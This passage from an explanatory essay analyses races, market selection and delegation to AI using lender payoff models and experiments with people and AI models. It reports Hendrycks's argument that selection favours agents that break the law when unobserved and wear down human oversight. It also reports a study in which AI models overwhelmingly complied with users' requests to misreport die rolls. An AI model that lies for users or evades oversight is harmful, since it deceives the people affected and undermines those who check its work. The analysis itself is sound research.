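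In this race only the winner's safety matters, whereas every careless lender adds to the damage. In later models all the players contribute to the risk or to the pace, and in most of them, too, having more players makes things worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a fixed pool of resources divided among firms that each split their share between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the more of the pool goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

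In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, two racing laboratories put 11% of their computing power into research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. The paper assumes the 75% figure, so the direction of change is more informative than the levels. If each new laboratory adds its own danger instead of taking a share of a fixed total, laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk rises in every case the paper tests, up to five laboratories.

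Competition can also cause delay. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that firms may hold an AI system back to learn from their rivals' experience, so too few firms deploy one. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play a race game in groups of three to five. Risky choices did not rise steadily with group size, but this is weak evidence about the effect of size because the larger groups also had different payoffs and longer prompts.

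### What one lender's restraint does

People who call one firm's restraint futile may mean that it costs the firm too much, that rivals take over the work and the harm continues, or that the firm will go out of business. Any of these can be true without the others.

Suppose ten lenders have b = 2, r = 3 and h = 4, and all of them delegate, which leaves each at −2. One lender then brings its reviewers back. It pays 2 in wages again, loses 3 in customers to faster rivals, and avoids 0.4, its tenth of the damage it was doing, so it is 4.6 worse off. The other nine together gain 3 in customers and avoid 3.6 of damage, for a total of 6.6, so the ten as a group are 2 better off. Each rival gains only about 0.7, which it might not notice. Whether the careful lender survives depends on its reserves and on how fast its customers and investors leave.

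These figures assume that the nine rivals do no more damage than before. But the customers who leave the careful lender still want loans, and the rivals approve those loans without review. The table shows the effect when part of the avoided damage returns this way.

| Share of the damage that returns | Careful lender | Nine rivals together | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.6 | +6.6 | +2 |
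| A quarter | −4.7 | +5.7 | +1 |
| Half | −4.8 | +4.8 | 0 |
| All | −5 | +3 | −2 |

Restraint prevents some damage in every row except the last. But when more than half of the damage returns, the lenders as a group lose more in wages than they avoid in damage. Borrowers, who are not in the table, might still be better off. The share of damage that returns can exceed the share of customers who leave, because applicants with forged payslips have the most reason to look for a lender that won't read their documents.

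In the race that Abraham and colleagues model, a country that holds back while its rival accelerates prevents none of the danger.

### How rivals respond

One player's restraint may also make its rivals more careful. The model by Armstrong and colleagues implies that restraint can reduce the risk of disaster even when a rival wins the race. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, or 0.4, because at any higher level the runner-up would gain by reducing its own safety to overtake the leader. If the runner-up publicly and irreversibly commits to full safety, the leader can choose full safety too and still win. The probability of disaster falls from 60% to zero, and the runner-up's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.5. With five teams, the leader would still have to guard against the third-placed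 team.

The response is weaker in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. If one of three laboratories cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three, the other two slow down from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve.

Small cuts in speed can even backfire in that model. Rivals slow down in response only if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what a laboratory keeps regardless of who wins, where N is the number of laboratories. Otherwise they speed up. The condition always holds with two laboratories, but the prize must be more than 3 times as large with three and more than 80 times as large with ten. When one laboratory slows, its rivals become more likely to win, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to slow down.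 In a crowded field, however, an extra month's lead also improves a rival's odds by more than it did before, which gives the rival a reason to speed up.

UChicago News reports a more hopeful result from the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which competitors should slow down if one firm credibly commits to caution. People seem to respond similarly. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players tended to follow their rival's previous choice.

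Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, calculate how slowing down affects a firm's payoff when its rival does not follow. Two firms develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. In one example, a firm with a small lead slows to the pace of safety research. If its rival catches up and also slows down, both stay safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gains a period of safety but loses its lead, and its expected payoff is 1.5% lower than if it had raced throughout.

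That is a small loss, and in a more dangerous race it becomes a gain. Above a certain level of risk, a leader does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does, because the time without danger is worth more to it than the lead. When the risk is low, no equilibrium of this kind has both firms keeping to the safe pace permanently.

### Restraint by a group

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), Schelling asked how large a group must be before its members gain from restraint even if nobody else joins. For the ten lenders, the smallest such group has eight members. The table compares each outcome with the one in which all ten delegate.

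| Lenders that keep their reviewers | Gain to each of them | Gain to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.6 | +0.7 |
| 5 | −1.7 | +3.7 |
| 8 | +0.5 | +5.9 |
| 10 | +2.0 | None left |

Without the positional gain, six lenders would be enough. Rivalry for customers raises the number to eight because every lender outside the group takes business from those inside it. With 100 lenders and the same b, r and h, the group would need 72 members, which is a slightly smaller share of the market, but 72 firms are much harder to bring together than eight.

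The outsiders gain more than ten times as much as the members of a group of eight, so each member would like to be an outsider. A member that left would gain 4.6 if the other seven stayed. Those seven would then be slightly worse off than if nobody had kept any reviewers, so they would have reason to leave too.

Smaller groups can gain when firms choose how much to automate instead of all or nothing. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, M of the N firms may choose their automation rate together. They count the sales that all M of them lose, but still ignore the losses of outsiders, so they automate too much by:

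ℓ(1 − M/N)/k

With ℓ = 0.35, k = 1 and four of the seven firms in the group, this is 0.15. The members automate 50% of their tasks, compared with a joint optimum of 35%. The three outsiders stay at 65%, because that is their dominant strategy.

Even two firms would gain a little by limiting automation together, because the first small cuts cost almost nothing. A firm that lowers its automation rate from 65% to 64% loses 0.005% of its old wage bill, while its six rivals together gain 60 times as much. A lender might face a similar trade-off if it reviewed only its largest loans.

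But a member would still gain by leaving. In the group of four, automation raises each member's profit by 2.8% of its old wage bill, compared with 1.6% when all seven firms choose separately. It raises each outsider's profit by 4.6%. For a member that leaves openly, the increase is 3.1%, even after the other three respond by raising their automation rate to 55%. With these numbers, the largest group that no member would gain by leaving has three firms, and it lowers the average automation rate only from 65% to 61%.

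Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect secrecy to make matters worse. Rivals cannot easily observe how much of its work a firm has automated, so a firm could break an agreement to limit automation without openly leaving it. Automation is also expensive to reverse, and the workers have already gone by the time the other firms retaliate.

### When one lender is decisive

In all these examples, each careful firm prevents its own share of the damage. In a threshold game, restraint has no effect on the damage until enough players exercise it, and then it prevents all the damage.

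Suppose investors stay calm as long as at least four of the ten lenders review their loans, and each lender loses 6 if fewer do. When exactly three others review, a fourth lender gives up 5 by joining them and avoids the loss of 6. It gains 1, and the other nine gain 57 between them. If any other number review, its restraint prevents no damage. The game therefore has equilibria in which exactly four lenders review and one in which none do. (The earlier game of chicken is the two-lender version, with a threshold of one.)

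A lender that cannot tell what the others will do should review its loans only if it thinks it has more than a 5/6 chance of being the decisive fourth reviewer. It could hardly be that confident without some communication. In the most favourable case, where each of the other nine independently reviews with a probability of one third, the chance that exactly three do so is 27%, and the loss would have to exceed about 18 for restraint to be worthwhile. With 100 lenders and a threshold of 40, the chance of being decisive is at most 8%. The drop from 27% to 8% is still much smaller than in the proportional model, where a lender's share of its own damage falls from a tenth to a hundredth.

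An agreement can be designed so that every player's choice is decisive. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by AI firms to give away part of any enormous profit, which makes losing the race less bad for a firm and so reduces the pressure to cut corners. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs. A firm therefore has reason to sign if it prefers that everyone be bound rather than no one, since it cannot end up bound alone. The drawback is that a single refusal prevents the pledge from taking effect.

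Thresholds that nobody designed are harder to use because nobody knows where they are. Suppose the ten lenders think investors require a minimum number of careful lenders, and that every number from one to ten is equally likely. Each lender then has a one in ten chance of being decisive, whatever the others do, so its expected benefit from its own restraint is h/10, the same as in the proportional model. The lender that gave up 4.6 would have a nine in ten chance of preventing nothing and a one in ten chance of sparing all ten lenders the whole loss.

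## Deliberate choice and market selection

So far, each lender has compared its payoffs and picked the better option. But delegation could spread through an industry even if no manager made that comparison. Suppose a few lenders drop their reviewers on a whim, and the savings let them grow while the others shrink. After some years, lenders would make most loans without review, as if each had chosen its dominant strategy.

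### Survival without intention

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) is the classic statement of this idea. Alchian argues that firms cannot foresee the results of their decisions well enough to maximise profit, but that those that make a profit survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. He imagines thousands of travellers who each pick a road out of Chicago at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, although none of the travellers planned their route.

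To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals. Luck may be enough for that, so Alchian warns against treating a firm's long survival as evidence that it chose wisely. If two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins once a second for eight hours a day, with each pair stopping when the winner of the first toss lost the lead, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

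Milton Friedman used the selection argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces the argument's later development. Sidney Winter, later with Richard Nelson, modelled firms that grow by reinvesting their earnings. If prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, the firms that maximise profit grow fastest and eventually dominate. But Nelson and Winter noticed that the most profitable way to run a firm may change with market conditions, and that growing firms change those conditions. In earlier work, Blume and Easley showed that inefficient firms can then drive out efficient ones, and that the market may never stabilise.

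Dutta and Radner found that when profits are uncertain, the policies that give a firm the best chance of survival are not those that maximise its expected profits. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) goes further, with a model in which the struggle for survival favours agents who make mistakes.

Delegation could therefore appear to succeed for years and still leave a firm behind its rivals. Suppose a lender without reviewers grows 5% more than a careful rival in each of the first nine years, but loses 40% of its capital to bad loans in the tenth. After nine years the market would appear to favour delegation, but over the full decade the lender shrinks by about 7% relative to the rival.

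### How fast selection works

Let x be the delegating firms' share of the market, and let g be the gap between their yearly growth rate and that of the other firms. In the rule that Hila recalls from evolutionary game theory, a strategy spreads when its payoff exceeds the population average. The average includes the delegating firms themselves, so they outgrow it by only (1 − x)g, and their share changes at the rate:

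x(1 − x)g

This is the replicator equation. Change is slow at first, when there are few delegating firms to grow, and slow again at the end, when few others are left to displace. The odds, x/(1 − x), grow at the constant rate g. When x rises from 1% to 50%, the odds rise from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln(99)/g years, or about 4.6/g.

| Growth advantage per year | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 99% |
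|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120 | 230 | 460 |
| 5% | 48 | 92 | 184 |
| 20% | 12 | 23 | 46 |

In an example with ten lenders, b = 2 and r = 3, in millions, and each lender has capital of 100 and reinvests half its profit. The first to delegate gains 5 and each rival loses customers worth 0.3, so the first earns 5.3 more than each rival. Its capital therefore grows about 2.7 percentage points a year faster than theirs. If that advantage lasted, the lender would need about 80 years to go from a tenth of the market to half.

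Imitation is much faster, and Alchian compares its role in business to that of heredity in biology. Suppose each lender that still has reviewers looks at one random rival a year and, if that rival delegates, has a 20% chance of copying it. This has the same effect as adding 20 percentage points to g, and it shortens the 80 years to less than ten.

Investors can also speed up selection, because a firm that attracts outside capital can expand without waiting for its own earnings. But Blume and Easley point out that investors with mistaken expectations may keep inefficient firms going. Takeovers are faster still, since a lender that delegates to AI can buy a rival and dismiss all its reviewers in a month.

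### Why the shared loss drops out

Market selection can favor delegation even when a firm would deliberately choose against it. In the earlier case of two lenders with b = 2, r = 3 and h = 12, each does best to keep its reviewers. Suppose each earns 20 while both do so. If one delegates anyway, its profit falls to 19, but its rival's falls to 11. The delegating lender earns less than before but now has more to reinvest than its rival.

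The shared oversight loss reduces both lenders' earnings by 6, so the difference between their earnings would be the same whatever the size of the loss. Only b and r affect which lender grows faster. Selection can therefore spread delegation until both lenders earn 10, even where retaining is the dominant strategy.

This holds only if everyone being compared shares the damage. Lenders in another region, with their own investors, would lose nothing and might outgrow both. The private losses in the ten-year example also still matter, because a careful rival avoids them.

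### Natural selection among AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the argument to firms, countries and the AI systems themselves. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three, since users adapt them to different tasks, developers build new versions from old ones, and some versions win more users.

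In Hendrycks's scenario, people check an AI's work carefully at first, then stop after months or years in which it needed no correction. Companies and countries that resist this lose out to those that go along. Competition also favours agents with looser constraints. An agent allowed to break the law when it will not get caught has more options than one that must never break it, so it will sometimes do better. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at human expense, whether or not they intend to.

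The three conditions show that selection will operate, but not what it will favour. In one of his own examples, the web browser, selection favoured safety: Internet Explorer lost its users partly because of its reputation for poor security. This happened because users noticed the failures, whereas the effects of careless lending take longer to show.

He has a stronger case on speed, because the pace of selection depends on the number of generations. A variant with a 2% advantage per generation needs 230 generations to grow from 1% to half of the population. If developers released a new version every week, that would take about four and a half years. He also accepts that the argument depends on competition, and that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent that competition.

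### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that this dependence weakens as AI replaces what people contribute. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can give their citizens less attention. The argument does not require AI systems to be selfish.

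Several pressures favor delegation to AI. Firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind, and investors prefer businesses that can expand by buying computing power instead of training people. Employers must also pay taxes and meet safety standards for human workers, but they have few equivalent obligations for AI. People stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes human work a worse alternative later.

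A manager or investor could weigh all of these reasons, so much of the account is about choice. The claim that those who resist will eventually give way to those who do not is about selection. Kulveit and colleagues give no growth rates for this process, and under the replicator equation it could take a decade or two centuries, depending on those rates. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled and the growth advantage fell to zero, selection would stop spreading delegation well before it reached the whole market.

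The spread of harmful customs used to be limited because communities that adopted them tended to lose out to others. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this limit will weaken once ideas can spread through AI systems without depending on healthy human communities.

### Races in which teams imitate the winners

Evolutionary models of AI races give exact conditions, but for developing AI rather than delegating to it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two teams racing for a prize. An unsafe team works s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p it suffers a disaster that wipes out its gains. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has brought larger gains, and occasionally try one at random.

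When the prize is close and much larger than any earnings along the way, the payoffs per unit of time are simple. They are scaled so that each team gets 1 if both are safe. If both are unsafe, each gets s(1 − p). If only one is unsafe, it expects 2s(1 − p), because it wins the whole prize unless disaster strikes, and the safe team gets nothing.

Both teams do better with mutual safety when s(1 − p) < 1, that is, when p > 1 − 1/s. Imitation favours safety only if a safe team does better than an unsafe one when opponents are equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This requires 3s(1 − p) < 1, that is, p > 1 − 1/(3s). The table gives the results for s = 1.5.

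| Risk of disaster | Better for both teams | What imitation favours | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Deadlock |
| 33% to 67% | Safe | Unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 67% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Stag hunt |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Stag hunt |

The two middle rows, which Han and colleagues treat as one "dilemma zone", differ if the teams can talk. At a risk of 70%, two teams that agreed on safety would have no reason to break the agreement, but teams that copied past winners would still drift towards unsafe development.

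Adding more teams widens the dilemma zone until safety no longer spreads by itself at any level of risk. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) reports that retaliation does not improve safe outcomes in a short race, even when some players start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) warn in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that punishing all risk-taking lowers welfare outside the dilemma zone when the risk is small enough for speed to benefit everyone.

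The problem can reverse in a long race, where earnings along the way matter more than the final prize. Safe strategies then spread more easily, and at some fairly low levels of risk the teams are more cautious than is best for them. Lending looks more like the long race because it has no final prize, but this is only an analogy. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the evolution of delegation to AI among the questions for future research.

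### Where selection is weak

Stephen Enke, an economist who developed Alchian's argument in 1951, expected selection to work when firms compete actively, but not when each has a monopoly. A lender with captive customers can keep its reviewers for as long as its owners will pay for them, and it can also keep a bad AI system.

Regulation can determine which firms stay in the market, regardless of how fast they grow. If a regulator licensed only lenders that review their loans, the others would have to leave, however profitable they were. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies that profit from AI will use their growing wealth to influence the rules.

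Some customers may pay for human judgement. If borrowers who account for a fifth of lending insisted on a loan officer, delegating lenders could take at most 80% of the market, and their growth advantage would disappear as they approached that limit. Lenders that still used loan officers would keep training reviewers, which would help any firm that later wanted to return to human decisions.

The argument from selection is weakest for states, which seldom disappear. A state that falls behind in military AI usually survives, but with less influence. Fear of losing influence may be enough to make its government delegate to AI, but that is a deliberate choice, which rivals can try to change by negotiating.

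### Telling choice from selection

Persuasion and communication can change deliberate choices, by showing a manager that delegation is riskier than it looks or giving two lenders in a stag hunt the confidence to keep their reviewers. But they don't reduce the growth advantage of a lender that ignores them. Suppose campaigners convinced lenders with 90% of the market to keep human review permanently. The lenders with the other 10% would grow to half the market in 110 years with a 2% annual growth advantage, and in 11 years with a 20% advantage. Persuasion might therefore be enough for a long time if selection is weak, but if selection is strong, somebody has to change how profitable delegation is.

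Asking managers will not settle whether deliberate choice or market selection is at work. In Alchian's example, wages rise and every businessman says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that use less labour still have lower costs and a better chance of survival, so the average firm comes to use less labour.

Following the same firms over time is more informative. Suppose two lenders start with equal market shares, and the proportion of their combined loan decisions that they delegate to AI rises from 20% to 30%.

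| | A's market share | Decisions A delegates | Decisions B delegates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 40% | None | 20% |
| Later, through selection | 75% | 40% | None | 30% |
| Later, through choice or imitation | 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |

The speed of adoption is another clue to how delegation spreads. Most banking leaders in the survey Gibson described expected autonomous credit decisions at scale by 2031. For selection alone to take delegation from 1% to 50% of a market in five years, delegating firms would need a growth advantage of about 90% a year. Established banks don't outgrow each other nearly that fast, so if the forecast comes true, choice or imitation will account for most of the change.

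Deliberate choice is harder to distinguish from imitation, because both appear as changes inside firms. If managers calculate, they should delegate first where their own savings are largest, sometimes before any rival has succeeded. Imitators should instead follow a visible success, even when their own costs are quite different from the successful firm's. A credible public warning about unreviewed loans would provide a further test. If managers are choosing deliberately, many lenders should bring reviewers back before the warning affects profits.

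## Experiments with people and AI models

Experimenters can set the payoffs in a game and watch how people respond, which nobody can do with real lenders. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran such an experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, though their game is about developing a technology rather than delegating to one. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps.

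The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied split them. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each pair of players faced only one of these maximums.

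### Which game the participants played

In a single round, the payoffs are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which is a deadlock, so two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones. The prize and the risk of a setback can change the game over a whole race. Let p be the maximum risk, and suppose each player makes the same choice in every round:

- Two Safe players each expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59.
- A Safe player facing an Unsafe one expects 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.
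- An Unsafe player facing a Safe one expects (1 − p) × (100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − p).
- Two Unsafe players each expect (1 − p) × (50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − p).

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game between fixed strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

This agrees with the equilibria that Domingos and Han derive. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma only at a maximum risk between about 13% and 51%, a range they did not test. In the stag hunt with a maximum risk of 60%, Safe is the better choice only if the rival is more than 68% likely to choose it too, while in the one with a maximum risk of 90%, a 3% chance is enough.

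But participants saw their rival's choice after every round and could respond to it. Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's last choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these available, always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can beat it with a single Unsafe choice. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a rival who does this wins the prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

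At 10% and 60%, the only equilibria now have both players choosing Unsafe throughout. At 60%, this gives each player 27.2 points, less than half of what they would get if both stayed Safe. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both to start with Safe and copy each other, so neither ever chooses Unsafe. Copying works here because a player can do better by losing. A player who starts Safe and then copies an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind, so cannot suffer a setback, and averages 16.6 points. Matching the rival from the start would yield only 6.8.

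No player loses anything when a rival has a setback, so the shared oversight loss h is zero. Two Unsafe players do badly at 60% only because each puts their own earnings at risk. The experiment can show how people compete for a prize, but not how they behave when their choices endanger each other.

### What people did

Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and expected a person's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, to help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels, although the equilibrium with copying strategies is all Unsafe at 60% and all Safe at 90%.

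At the 10% risk level, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The differences between risk levels look like a response to risk, but they are not significant in regressions that control for nationality. South Africans made up 69% of participants at 10%, compared with 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing the first results.

Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last choice. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

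The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. After a round in which only one player chose Unsafe, that player was slightly more likely to choose it again if further ahead.

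The influence of the rival's choice is also uncertain. Domingos and Han preregistered a type of regression that allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. In that regression, the effect is less than half as large and falls just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start. Domingos and Han warn against interpreting these associations as causal.

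They also fitted an evolutionary model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. A player using strategy B switches to strategy A with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (A's payoff − B's payoff)))

The larger β is, the more payoffs affect which strategy a player adopts. The best fit has β = 0.01, at which a player comparing two strategies would adopt the one worth 50 points more only 62% of the time. With β = 2, the model predicts Unsafe play 98% of the time at 60% risk and 2% of the time at 90% risk, but people were far less sensitive to payoffs than that.

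### AI models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven AI models play the two-player race against copies of themselves and compared their choices with those of the human participants. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

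People also varied much more than any one model did. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play, they found eleven common patterns, and people used all of them. Nearly all the sequences from the two Claude models fell into two patterns, both beginning with mutual Safe play. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never did when it was high, so it followed the payoffs much more closely than people did.

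Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the models' prompt. Changing the executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points across the models they tested this way. Among people, measured willingness to gamble had almost no relation to Unsafe play. A firm that delegated such decisions to a model could therefore change how much risk it takes by changing one sentence in the prompt, perhaps without meaning to.

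In races with three to five players and no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the executive was described as risk-seeking, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because choosing Unsafe puts a player in the lead. This also makes the human data hard to interpret, since human winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

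A model can choose an action without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time, though the seven models may do better.

### Delegates with a shared target

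Other experiments test delegation itself. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, gave each member of a six-person group 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they all lost it.

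Each player keeps 20 if everyone gives 20, but can expect only 4 if nobody gives anything. A player who gives nothing while the others reach the target keeps 40, so everyone wants the target reached but would prefer others to pay for it.

Some participants played for themselves. Others chose one of five ready-made artificial agents or set the rules for their own, and could not change their agent once play began. Eight of the 12 groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with 13 of 15 groups with ready-made agents and 7 of 8 with customised ones. These samples are small, and if delegation made no difference, the delegating groups would still show an advantage at least this large by chance about one time in six.

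Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the agents worked as commitment devices. People who feel betrayed by a free-rider may stop contributing, but an agent keeps following its instructions. But most participants said they would rather make the decisions themselves next time. Payoffs were more unequal with delegation.

A larger experiment, reported in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), found that delegation can make groups less successful. The 460 participants played in groups of four, and a group that missed its target of 80 had a 50% chance of losing everything. Participants who delegated filled in a table that set how much their agent would give, depending on what the others had given in the previous round. They could also have the agent switch to a second table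 when the account reached an amount they chose.

In the first game, 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with 42 of the 71 that delegated. The difference was clearest when players could choose among five contribution levels. In that version, 91% of the groups that played for themselves succeeded, but only about half of those that delegated did. With three levels, success rates did not differ significantly. Delegating groups contributed more in the three-level version, but they overshot the target, averaging 92 in the first game.

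People playing for themselves could watch the account and adjust their contributions. Agents could respond only in ways their principals had planned, so the commitment that may prevent angry withdrawals also prevented last-minute corrections. The consequences of an error depend on the payoffs. With a 50% risk of loss, four players who each give half keep 20 each, the same amount they would expect if they all gave nothing. If the group falls short at 76, each member can expect only 10.5 on average. Higher contributions therefore don't show that a group is doing better.

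Terrucha and colleagues then surprised participants with a second game. Participants whose delegates had failed raised their contributions, while groups that had failed without delegates contributed less than groups that had succeeded. This may mean that people take a bad result less personally when agents produced it. But only seven groups without delegates had failed, so the comparison is weak.

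The timing of errors may help explain the earlier success of delegation. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) uses an evolutionary model to compare errors people make when choosing a delegate with errors they make during play, and finds that choosing the wrong delegate does less harm. Delegation's advantage should shrink when people playing for themselves make few mistakes, as they did with five contribution levels.

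### Delegates that cheat

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied a task with no rival. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported the results, earning 1 cent for a one and up to 6 cents for a six. They could report the rolls themselves or have an AI system do it. The way they gave their instructions made a large difference:

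| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the system | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that cheating is morally easier when people can turn a dial towards profit and leave the details to the machine than when they have to spell out the lie, as in "if the roll is two, report six". Their measure is strict, since it counts any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, but the main findings also hold when they use the reported rolls instead. The results were similar when participants could choose whether to delegate.

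In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans to. But about half of the human agents refused requests for full cheating, although they were paid to comply, while the AI models overwhelmingly complied. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current systems may behave differently. A strongly worded ban on cheating in that task reduced cheating the most, but a developer can't write one for every task.

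This suggests that a lender that replaces an employee with an AI system could lose someone who might refuse to falsify a borrower's income. It also suggests that a manager who would never order someone to falsify income might still tell a system to maximise approvals.

### Why the findings differ

Planning in advance may affect people's behaviour more than delegating to a machine does. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment by de Melo and colleagues in which people behaved more fairly when they acted through a programmed agent. The effect was the same when people stated in advance what they would do in each situation, without any mention of programming an agent. Planning before play can protect cooperation if the main threat is a hasty reaction to what others do, but it gives no such protection in the die task, where participants have nobody else's behaviour to react to.

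The style of instruction also matters. The agents in the shared-target experiments followed explicit rules or had fixed behaviour, so people had little room to hint at selfishness and leave the details to the machine. But explicit rules do not guarantee good conduct. Honesty in the die task fell from 95% to 75% even when people had to write such rules.

Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis are comparing several kinds of instruction across four games, in a programme designed for 3,200 participants. Their research centre, RC Trust (2026), reports the first results. Delegation made people more generous in the dictator game, where one person decides how much to give another, but reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game (also called chicken). The last three games are closest to the lenders' situation, but RC Trust does not report the size of the effects.

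The dictator game result is surprising because Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber found that people who delegate to other humans tend to pick agents who give away less. Shifting the blame therefore can't fully explain how people behave when they delegate to AI.

Participants in all four games were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing for themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma, this habit could make delegation more common even as delegation lowered everyone's earnings. Imitation among firms can have a similar effect.

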